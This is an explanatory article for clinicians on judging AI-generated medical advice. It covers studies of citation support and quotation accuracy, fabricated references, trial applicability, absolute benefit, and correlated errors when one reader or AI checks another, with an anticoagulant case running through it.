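To measure claim support, researchers have to read the sources, which takes a long time when there are thousands of them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated the work with a system they named SourceCheckup:

1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question that the page can answer.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
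3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. For example, it would split a sentence that gives one percentage for men and another for women into two.
4. Software downloads the sources, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every source.

A statement counts as supported if any source in the list contains evidence for it. This standard is generous, because a doctor who opens the link beside a statement may find no evidence for it there, even though another source in the list supports it.

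To test the last step, three doctors judged whether the source supported the statement in each of 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view on 88% of the pairs. On average, any two of the doctors agreed with each other on 85%, so GPT-4 did about as well as another doctor would have. The doctors' disagreements show that whether a passage supports a statement can be a matter of opinion.

The team put 1,200 questions to five models, with these results:

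| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search got rid of nearly all the dead links, but about 30% of GPT-4's statements still lacked support. Doctors reviewed 110 of these statements and agreed that 105 had no support in the sources. The published version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 800 questions. It found that about 30% of statements from a newer model, GPT-4o with web search, also lacked support, and nearly half of that model's answers contained at least one such statement.

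The 30% figure doesn't mean that 30% of links were misleading, because answers without sources also lowered the score. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. Of the answers with sources, a little over two-thirds had support for every statement. A doctor notices a missing link at once but has to read a source to discover that it doesn't contain the claim.

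GPT-4 with web search cited sources that supported every statement in close to 80% of its answers to questions written from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, but in about 30% of its answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Wu and colleagues point out that a single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and need several sources. A clinician deciding whether to restart an anticoagulant after a brain haemorrhage would also need more than one source.

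### Quotations in place of links

An AI system could save the reader some of this work by showing the exact words that support each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested how well 14 models do this in *Verifiable by Construction*. They used the American Diabetes Association's standards of care and three American Heart Association guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol and the prevention of heart disease. An LLM wrote 222 questions from 74 sections of these documents. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third described a patient, and a third asked how to discuss a decision with a patient.

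Every model received the same guideline sections for each question, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a word-for-word quotation after each claim. Software and a separate LLM then scored the answers on several measures, including these:

citation coverage = claims with a citation ÷ all claims

verbatim compliance = quotations that match the cited section ÷ all quotations

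certified claim rate = claims that matching quotations fully support ÷ all claims

A claim here is a sentence with at least one checkable clinical statement. The matching rule allows formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, but not paraphrase. The LLM judged whether the quotations supported a claim using only the question, the claim and its quotations, much like a doctor who reads the quotation but doesn't open the guideline.

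The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 show where claims drop out:

| Share of all claims | GPT-5.4 (536 claims) | Claude Opus 5 (658 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a citation | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Has a matching quotation | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Quotation supports at least part of the claim | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Quotation supports the whole claim | 75.6% | 37.1% |
| Whole claim has support after a search for better quotations | 92.7% | 85.1% |

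The two models score almost the same until the quotation has to support the whole claim. All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but more than 60% of its claims contained something the quotations didn't cover. GPT-5 mini had the highest certified claim rate, at 78.3%. Some small models had trouble quoting accurately. For example, only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guideline.

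#### What partial support means

In one answer, Opus 5 advised counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation covered the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. In another answer, GLM-5.2 recommended two cholesterol drugs and gave doses for each, but its quotation named the drugs without giving any doses.

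A partly supported claim may still be true, because the missing detail may be correct and appear elsewhere in the guideline. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM search the sections that Opus 5 had received, and it found text covering the missing part for 316 of the 345 claims where the problem was an added detail. Opus 5 therefore had the evidence for most of these claims but quoted too little of it. Counting this text raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%.

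A doctor who sees only the quotation can't tell whether the details the AI added are correct or invented, though. She can use the quotation to narrow her search to the details it leaves out, such as the 12 weeks or the dose of a statin.

Additions made up most of the shortfall, but the researchers also recorded three ways in which a claim can overstate its source:

- It makes a recommendation sound stronger than it is.
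- It applies a finding to a wider group of patients.
- It presents an association as a cause.

Overstated strength was the most common of these errors in Opus 5's answers, with 40 cases among the 645 claims that had a matching quotation, compared with 14 among 527 for GPT-5.4. These errors are rarer than additions but more worrying, because quoting more of the source will reveal the mismatch but won't make the claim right. For the 78-year-old woman, the guideline says that doctors "may consider" restarting an anticoagulant. An AI answer that changed this to "should restart" would link to the right document and passage but overstate the recommendation.

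#### How far to trust the scores

Part of the gap between the two models comes from the length of their claims, since a longer claim contains more for a quotation to support. More than half of Opus 5's claims with a matching quotation were at least 35 words long, compared with under a third of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 also did better on claims of similar length. For claims under 25 words, its quotations gave full support 81% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 5's.

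The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The original prompt asked for a short passage, and some models may have just followed that instruction. When the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, GPT-5.4's certified claim rate rose to 88.2% and Opus 5's to 54.0%. Some of that rise could be chance, because Opus 5 had scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeats of the original test. Still, 13 of the 14 models improved, and a clinician can easily add the same request to a question.

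The scores also depend on the LLM that judged support, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the study's authors judged 70 of the same cases without first seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 of its ratings of full support. Of the 30 cases it had rated as partial support, one author thought four deserved full support and the other thought five did. DeepSeek was a little stricter than the two authors, and if it was equally strict throughout, Opus 5's certified claim rate would be nearer 45% than 37%. Another LLM, Grok 4.3, was stricter still, but GPT-5.4 scored well above Opus 5 with either judge. Among claims with a matching quotation, Grok found full support for 64% of GPT-5.4's and 30% of Opus 5's, compared with 77% and 38% for DeepSeek.

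The test was easy in one respect, because each question came from a guideline section that contained the answer, and the search step usually found that section. Real questions often have no guideline section that answers them. Zhang and colleagues also note that a guideline can fully support a claim that is wrong, because the guideline itself may be out of date.

### Checking citations by machine

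If an LLM can judge whether a source supports a claim about as well as a doctor can, it could check citations before the doctor reads them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes splitting a long answer into single facts and checking each against the source documents, because retrieving documents doesn't by itself validate or correct individual claims.

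Shin and colleagues tested an automated checker on 270 references that experts had already classified, 62 of which had a problem. The checker used chain-of-verification, in which an LLM writes questions that would expose an error, answers them separately, and then compares the answers with the original text. According to Yesil Science, it found 60 of the 62 faulty references (96.8% sensitivity) and correctly passed 98.6% of the sound ones (specificity), which implies about three false alarms among the other 208.

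The checker's usefulness depends on how common errors are. In 1,000 references with GPT-5.5's error rate of 11.5%, it would find about 111 of the 115 bad ones, miss four, and wrongly flag about 12 good ones. Roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be right, and a reference that passed would have less than a 1% chance of being bad. Those are very good odds for a busy clinician, if the checker works as well outside cardiology.

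However, most of the errors in that study were wrong PubMed numbers, which a program can find by comparing two titles. Judging whether a passage supports every part of a claim is harder, and Grok and DeepSeek differed on this by up to 13 percentage points on the two models. A tool that reports "citations verified" may have confirmed only that the papers exist and the links are right, so a clinician needs to know which check it ran.

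### Errors already in the literature

People also cite papers for things that the papers don't contain. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* cites research from well before LLMs existed that found such errors in roughly one in four citations in medical journals. An automated check of 2,898 citations in open-access papers found that 34% were erroneous, according to preliminary results presented at the Peer Review Congress. These rates are close to the 30% of statements that lacked support in SourceCheckup, but the studies counted different things, so the similarity doesn't show that AI systems cite as accurately as researchers do.

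Checking a claim against its cited source can miss errors that were already in the source. Suppose a review article misreports a trial, and an AI system repeats the review's sentence with a link to the review. The link works and the passage supports every part of the claim, but the claim is still wrong. For a decision that matters, the doctor has to follow the review's reference to the trial itself.

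Invented references have also entered the published literature, but they remain very rare. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit by Columbia University researchers, who identified 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. The rate rose twelvefold between 2023 and 2025.

### Does the main apixaban trial support 5 mg for her?

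Suppose the AI system supports suggestion (b), 5 mg of apixaban twice daily, with a link to ARISTOTLE, the main trial of apixaban in atrial fibrillation, which Granger and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011. The paper exists and the link opens it. According to the abstract, the trial compared apixaban at 5 mg twice daily with warfarin, an older anticoagulant, in 18,201 patients. An AI system could quote the dose word for word, and a doctor who read only the abstract would think it confirmed the suggestion.

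The exception is in the methods section. Patients who met the same age, weight and creatinine criteria that the FDA label uses received 2.5 mg twice daily, so the woman would have received the lower dose. Only about 5% of the apixaban group did, which may be why it isn't in the abstract.

Splitting the advice into separate claims shows what the paper can support:

| Claim | Does ARISTOTLE support it? |
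|---|---|
| Apixaban prevented more strokes than warfarin | Yes |
| Most patients in the trial took 5 mg twice daily | Yes, among those assigned to apixaban |
| This patient should take 5 mg twice daily | No, the trial's own rule gives her 2.5 mg |
| She would do better on apixaban than on no anticoagulant | No, the trial compared two anticoagulants |

The last row concerns suggestion (a), on whether she should restart apixaban at all. ARISTOTLE can't support that suggestion, even if the AI system quotes the paper accurately. Her doctor needs a trial in which some patients took no anticoagulant, such as ENRICH-AF.

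## Judging whether the evidence supports the advice for this patient

An AI system can quote real papers accurately and still give bad advice. The papers describe what happened to other people, so concluding that this patient should take a drug requires an inference beyond what the papers report. The people in the study may have been too different from the patient, or the benefit may be too small to justify the harm. Other studies may have found the opposite, or five supporting papers may all come from one trial.

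Research on AI citations often omits this step. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not assess whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

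### Comparing the study with the patient

Doctors learn to break a trial into four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). They can then compare each part with the patient's case.

| Part of the trial | What to ask | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Are the trial's patients like this one in age, disease stage, kidney function and earlier treatment? | The trial enrolled women whose cancer had come back, but this patient has just finished her first treatment |
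| Intervention | Is it the same drug, dose and timing? | The trial gave one large dose a year, but the advice is for a daily tablet |
| Comparator | Is it the alternative this patient would otherwise get? | The trial compared two anticoagulants, but the choice is between an anticoagulant and none |
| Outcome | Does it matter to the patient, and did the trial run long enough to show it? | The drug lowered cholesterol, but nobody counted heart attacks |

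The first two mismatches come from *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026), which tested how AI models weigh medical evidence. One case involved a claim about olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, as maintenance treatment after a first course of chemotherapy. The researchers added a favourable result from women who had relapsed, which doesn't bear on that claim. In another case, the starting evidence showed that vitamin D with calcium reduced falls in older people, and the researchers added a trial that found more falls with a large annual dose of vitamin D.

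GPT-5.5 correctly ignored the result from the wrong patients in all three cases that included one, and it recognised the conflicting result in all three cases that included one. So a model can make these comparisons when someone gives it a precise claim and the right passage. A doctor's question is usually less precise, and the AI system can't compare a trial's patients with facts about this patient that the doctor left out.

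No trial matches a patient exactly, so the doctor has to decide whether the differences would change the treatment's effect. A 78-year-old will probably respond to a drug much as the 74-year-olds in a trial did. Weak kidneys are a more important difference if the kidneys clear the drug, because more of it will stay in the blood.

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found an error of this kind in OpenEvidence's answer about miscarriage, which included research that did not apply. They reviewed the existing research on the tool and then asked it specific questions about drug treatment, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin association of health science librarians. The notice adds that most earlier research had overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources.

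Because the researchers selected the questions themselves, the study can show that an error happens but not how often it happens in ordinary use. It is therefore better evidence about what to look for than about how far to trust OpenEvidence overall. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy quotes Bergsbaken's advice to use AI tools alongside other resources.

The patient's country also affects whether advice applies, since available drugs and tests differ. The Toronto library review *OpenEvidence* notes that the tool's answers often assume a doctor in the United States unless the question names another country. Giving the location may not fully solve this. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries ran searches on ten common conditions and gave their location each time. They rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but the US searches scored better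 on agreement with guidelines. That comparison is tentative because there were only 80 ratings, all by the study's own authors.

### Relative and absolute benefit

Suppose the trial does fit the patient. An AI system may then report, correctly, that the drug "cuts strokes by two-thirds". This is the relative reduction, and it gives no indication of how many strokes there were to prevent. For that, the doctor needs the absolute reduction:

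absolute reduction = risk without the drug × relative reduction

Dividing 1 by the absolute reduction gives the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take the drug for one of them to avoid a stroke. Here are two invented patients who take the same drug for a year:

| | Higher-risk patient | Lower-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke risk without the drug | 9% | 0.9% |
| Stroke risk with the drug | 3% | 0.3% |
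| Relative reduction | 67% | 67% |
| Absolute reduction | 6 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 17 | 167 |

Now suppose the drug also causes two extra major bleeds a year in every 100 people who take it. The AI system's sentence about two-thirds fewer strokes is true for both groups of patients, but the trade-off differs. Among 100 patients like the first, the drug prevents six strokes and causes two bleeds, which most people would accept. Among 100 like the second, it causes more than three bleeds for every stroke it prevents.

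The calculation assumes that the relative reduction is the same at every level of risk. That is often roughly right, but doctors should check it when a patient is far outside the range the trial covered. The calculation also requires an estimate of the patient's own risk without the drug. If an AI answer gives only a relative figure, the doctor can ask for the number of events per 100 patients in each group, for both benefits and harms, and the length of follow-up.

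### Evidence the answer leaves out

A doctor can check every study cited in an AI's answer and still not notice that a relevant one is missing. The way the AI searches for studies can cause such omissions. In Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, Alex Knapp, a student at the University of Chicago, explains that standard search software ranks articles by how closely their words and meaning match the question. The ranking doesn't account for an article's quality or age, or whether later research has contradicted it.

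Knapp's example is the use of stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, in patients with stable chest pain. For years doctors thought the benefit was obvious. Then a trial called COURAGE challenged that view, and a later trial, ISCHEMIA, strengthened the challenge. Just after COURAGE, a search would still have returned more papers in favour of stents than against them, because the older papers outnumbered the new one. Knapp also cites work by Javadi and colleagues, in which contradictory documents cut the accuracy of retrieval-based systems by up to 20%.

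Such reversals are fairly common. Prasad and Cifu counted them in roughly 13% of the articles on medical practice that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in one year.

It is less clear how far this applies to a particular product. One reader showed Knapp's essay to OpenEvidence. According to its reply, its search gives weight to recent papers and strong study designs, and it points out disagreements. That may be true, but a chatbot's description of its own software is weak evidence. The reply also included the caveat that an unqualified answer on a disputed topic may mean the system has missed the dispute.

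A doctor can check for two warning signs in seconds: a reference list with nothing from the last two years, and a confident answer to a question the doctor knows is controversial. The doctor can then ask the AI system which recent studies contradict its conclusion, as another of the essay's readers suggested. For an important decision, it's safer to search PubMed as well for randomised trials of the drug in that condition, because the same AI system may miss the same studies again.

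### Counting studies instead of papers

A single trial can produce many papers, so several papers that agree can be weaker evidence than they seem. After the main report, researchers often publish others on side effects, subgroups such as older patients, and longer follow-up.

The difference matters because a second independent trial is unlikely to repeat a chance result. Suppose a drug does nothing, and any trial of it has a 1 in 40 chance of seeming to show a benefit. The chance that two independent trials would both seem to show one is 1 in 1,600. But if the first trial's result was a fluke, a second paper about the same patients will probably report the same false benefit.

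Krishna and colleagues tested whether AI models keep track of this. They built 14 test cases, which they call clinical families. Each consists of a medical claim, some initial evidence and several reports that could be added to it. Three of the original ten families dealt with whether an added report came from a new study, and the models faced two separate tasks:

1. In the recognition task, the model saw two new reports and had to pick the one from an independent study. The researchers ran this ten times per family, swapping the order of the reports for half the runs.
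2. In the aggregation task, the model saw one new report with the initial evidence and had to judge how well everything together supported the claim. Its answer included a yes-or-no entry for independent corroboration. The researchers ran this five times for each report.

One family concerned erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The initial evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial. One new report was a later analysis of STRIVE, and the other was the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 correctly picked ARISE all ten times in the recognition task, but in the aggregation task it wrongly marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration all five times.

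The other two families, on an asthma drug and a kidney disease drug, gave the same result. GPT-5.5 scored 10 out of 10 for recognition and made the same error in 5 out of 5 aggregation runs. It treated an exact copy of a passage as a duplicate every time, so the problem arose only when the second report was a different paper.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the two prompts. The recognition prompt included the rule that a follow-up paper from the same trial is not independent, but the aggregation prompt did not. When the researchers added such a rule for the kidney disease family, GPT-5.5 stopped making the error. It apparently could apply the rule but needed a reminder, which a doctor's ordinary question won't include.

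The researchers then tried a fuller instruction on two new families, about HIV and lung cancer. They labelled each report with its trial and told the models to group the reports by trial before judging the evidence. In both families, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in 4 out of 5 runs to none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in every run with or without the instruction.

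That makes only five families designed purely to test independence, and the researchers selected them, so the results can't show how often the error occurs in practice. Repeating a question five times shows that an answer is stable but doesn't add new cases. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's best model. The model got the number of supporting studies wrong, but its verdict on the claim may still have been right, because one good trial may be enough.

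A doctor can do the same grouping by hand. Most modern trials have a registration number, which often appears at the end of the abstract. Numbers from the main US registry start with "NCT". Two papers with the same number come from the same trial. If the number is missing, a doctor can usually tell whether the trial is the same from its name, hospitals and enrolment dates. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, need a similar check because two of them may include mostly the same trials.

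### When the fault is in the literature

The doctor also relies on the papers being sound. In the Columbia University audit, Maxim Topaz and colleagues scanned about 2.5 million papers and found the 4,046 probable fakes in 2,810 of them. They published it in *The Lancet* on May 7, 2026.

Their software looked up each reference by its PubMed number and compared the title on record with the title in the paper. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the claimed title and classed the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it. CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be false alarms. But the team had to leave out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. Invented references may well be more common among those.

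The share of papers with at least one fake has risen quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fake reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Topaz and colleagues think AI writing tools are a likely cause of the fake references, but they also mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, but in one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were invented. These used the names of real urologists.

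Fabrication was 57% more common in review articles than in other papers. This matters for AI advice because reviews state broad conclusions in plain sentences, which makes them convenient sources for search tools. If a review cites a trial that doesn't exist, the AI system can still quote and link to the review accurately, and the doctor will discover the problem only by looking for the trial.

Corrections are unlikely to help soon. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. But even at the 2026 rate, 276 of every 277 papers contained no fake that the audit could detect. Misreported real trials are a much more common problem, and clinicians can catch both by looking up the original trial.

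### The trials on restarting an anticoagulant

Suggestion (a) was to restart apixaban in the 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, who had a brain haemorrhage last year. An AI system could support this with several meta-analyses of observational studies. According to *Personalized Medicine, Public Health and Patient-Centred Aspects in the Prevention of Stroke*, such analyses suggested that anticoagulants prevented ischaemic strokes in these patients without significantly more brain haemorrhages. Even if every citation is accurate, the studies could understate the risk of bleeding, because doctors chose who restarted and may well have picked the patients who seemed least likely to bleed again.

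Randomised trials avoid that bias. At least three have tested anticoagulants in patients like her:

| Trial | Patients, all with atrial fibrillation | Anticoagulant | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE-AF | Recent brain haemorrhage while taking an anticoagulant | Apixaban | An antiplatelet drug such as aspirin, or neither |
| PRESTIGE-AF | Brain haemorrhage without an injury or similar cause | Apixaban or a related drug | An antiplatelet drug, or neither |
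| ENRICH-AF | Earlier brain haemorrhage | Edoxaban | No anticoagulant |

APACHE-AF matches her case most closely, since she was taking an anticoagulant before her doctors stopped it and the proposed drug is apixaban. But the trial was small, and its protocol, *Apixaban versus Antiplatelet drugs or no antithrombotic drugs after anticoagulation-associated intraCerebral HaEmorrhage*, describes the aim as estimating event rates to help plan a larger one. In 2021 Schreuder and colleagues reported similar rates of stroke or vascular death in the two groups, but a trial this small could have missed a real benefit or harm.

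PRESTIGE-AF enrolled patients with atrial fibrillation who had survived a brain haemorrhage, at 75 centres in six European countries between 2019 and 2023. Its design paper, *Prevention of Stroke in Intracerebral Haemorrhage Survivors with Atrial Fibrillation*, lists two main outcomes, ischaemic stroke and another brain haemorrhage. Veltkamp and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2025 that patients on an anticoagulant had far fewer ischaemic strokes but more brain haemorrhages, which is why it was useful to keep the two outcomes separate. An AI system that cited the trial only for the reduction in ischaemic strokes would mislead the doctor, even though the citation was accurate.

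The August 2026 results of ENRICH-AF showed the same pattern in different patients, so they count as independent corroboration. *Neuroimaging Markers Associated With Recurrent Stroke in Intracerebral Hemorrhage and Atrial Fibrillation* does not, because it analyses brain scans from PRESTIGE-AF. If an answer linked to this paper, the design paper and the main report, all three references would be to the same trial.

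In ENRICH-AF, edoxaban caused about six extra major bleeds per 100 patients without clearly reducing strokes overall, so on average it did more harm than good. Some patients may still benefit, depending on their risks of ischaemic stroke and of another haemorrhage.

Suppose an anticoagulant prevents two-thirds of ischaemic strokes and triples the risk of a brain haemorrhage. The tripling is close to what ENRICH-AF found for haemorrhagic strokes, while the other numbers in this example are invented. For 100 patients over a year:

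| | Low risk of another haemorrhage | High risk of another haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic strokes, without the drug → with it | 6 → 2 | 6 → 2 |
| Brain haemorrhages, without the drug → with it | 1 → 3 | 3 → 9 |
| Total | 7 → 5 | 9 → 11 |

The drug helps the first group and harms the second. But brain haemorrhages kill more often than ischaemic strokes, so counting them equally may overstate the drug's benefit. If one haemorrhage counts as twice as bad as one ischaemic stroke, the benefit and harm cancel out in the first group. The patient's view also matters, since she may fear one kind of stroke more than the other.

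The site of her first bleed helps to show which column she is closer to, because bleeds in the outer parts of the brain tend to recur more often. Her family doctor can find the site in last year's scan report. If the bleed was in the outer brain, the case for restarting is weak. If it was deep, the decision depends on estimates of both risks, which a stroke specialist is better placed to make.

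## Getting a second read from a colleague or another AI

The woman's family doctor could send the scan report to a stroke specialist or give the case to another AI system. But if two readers tend to make the same mistakes, they will often agree when both are wrong, and the doctor may take their agreement as confirmation.

### Who settles a disagreement

Breast screening has relied on second reads for decades. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may decide the doubtful ones, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. AI has made other arrangements possible:

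| Arrangement | Example | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians read independently | Standard breast screening in Germany | A consensus conference or an arbitrator |
| AI reads alongside clinicians who can't see its result | ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial | A consensus conference |
| AI reads after the clinician | A doctor gives a chatbot a case and a proposed diagnosis | Usually the same doctor |
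| AI chooses which cases get two readers | MASAI, another Swedish screening trial | The radiologists |
| One AI system checks another | Several models answer and software counts the votes | A voting rule, or the doctor who asked |

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in ScreenTrustCAD, a mammogram with a high enough AI risk score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it. The software could refer a case for discussion but couldn't decide it.

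A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has no such conference. She is one of the two readers and also decides which of them is right. Clinicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model, and their supervision may lower accuracy, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes sending disagreements to an independent second clinician instead.

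Their invented example shows how much this could matter. In 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0%, only the AI in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. Exactly one of them is wrong in 14% of cases, and the final error rate depends on what happens to those:

| Rule for disagreements | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| The doctor's answer always stands | 9.5% |
| The AI's answer always stands | 7.5% |
| A third reader decides and is right 80% of the time | 4.3% |
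| A third reader decides and is always right | 1.5% |

The table assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same answer, so nobody checks those cases further. A colleague would have to review 140 of the 1,000 cases, which is a lot for a small practice but much less work than reading every case twice.

### Why the readers' errors need to differ

Suppose two doctors each miss 20% of cases of a disease. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses tend to fall on the same patients, both miss more. For two readers with the same miss rate p, whose misses have correlation ρ:

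share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, three times the figure for independent readers.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one reader's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two readers who don't confer can still miss the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. If each reader misses 10% of the easy cases, which make up three-quarters of the total, and 50% of the hard ones, each misses 20% overall. Both readers would then miss the same 7% of cases, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated.

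Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. Amoei and colleagues recount that Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program, and that the versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Mammography software also has more trouble with the cancers that radiologists miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer of two versions gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some interval cancers may not have been visible to anyone at the screening. Still, the software could help radiologists find some of the interval cancers that it scores highest.

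A second read can be worth having even if the errors aren't fully independent. In the invented example, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5%, about twice that, and Amoei and colleagues conclude that a hospital with such figures can't rely on independence. But the correlation between the errors is only about 0.1, and the AI is right in 84% of the cases that the doctor gets wrong.

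They want hospitals to measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting an AI tool, and to reject the tool if shared errors exceed a limit such as 1.2 times the number expected by chance. But shared errors are too rare for a small audit to measure precisely. At the example's error rates, a doctor and an AI with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer for that many patients. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that compares unaided clinicians with an LLM in this way on a hospital's own cases.

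### When one AI checks another

Asking another AI system is the quickest way to get a second read, but its errors are likely to resemble the first system's. LLMs learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways. If a mistake is common in that text, several models can learn it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, and that more accurate models also made more similar errors. A doctor who uses another company's product for a second read therefore gets a somewhat more independent opinion, but perhaps less so as models improve.

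Two 2026 studies outside medicine give an idea of the size of the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. (These correlations describe how far the forecasts were off, so they can't go straight into the formula for missed cases.)

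Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. When they combined models in groups of three, the majority answer was no more accurate than the best model in the group. On about 6% of the questions, all three models chose the same wrong option, so a doctor comparing their answers would have had no warning.

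The dangerous errors clustered on a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, at least 18 of the 34 models chose an answer that could lead to significant harm or delay, and on one, 33 did. Asking the same model again was also a weak check, because the models were almost as consistent when they were dangerously wrong (88% on average) as when they were right (95%), where 100% means giving the same answer every time. The models tested were ones that a hospital can run on its own computers, and such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

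Wrong answers also tend to look reasonable. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) classified 358 wrong diagnoses from 11 models and found that 87% were plausible alternatives to the right one. A second reader who only asks whether the diagnosis is plausible would miss most of these errors.

A clinician can also have an AI look for errors in a decision already made. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 LLMs on pairs of clinical texts, one correct and one containing an error. The models could find the relevant passage but tended to give the same verdict on both versions. A model that flags both versions will catch the error but also raise a false alarm about the correct text. Its output may help a doctor decide where to look, but she still has to judge the passage herself.

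AI checkers do better when they can compare answers with a record outside the models, as the automated check that found 60 of 62 faulty references did. When no such record exists, a human colleague is probably the more independent reader. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and LLMs on 2,133 written cases in 2025, and Amoei and colleagues report that the models' errors were more like one another's than like the physicians'.

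### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of second reads with AI is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), run within Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, with a median age of about 54, to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This procedure cut their reading workload by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one human reader.

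The researchers needed to know whether dropping the second radiologist for most women meant missing more cancers. They ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the AI-supported method would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the control group's. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

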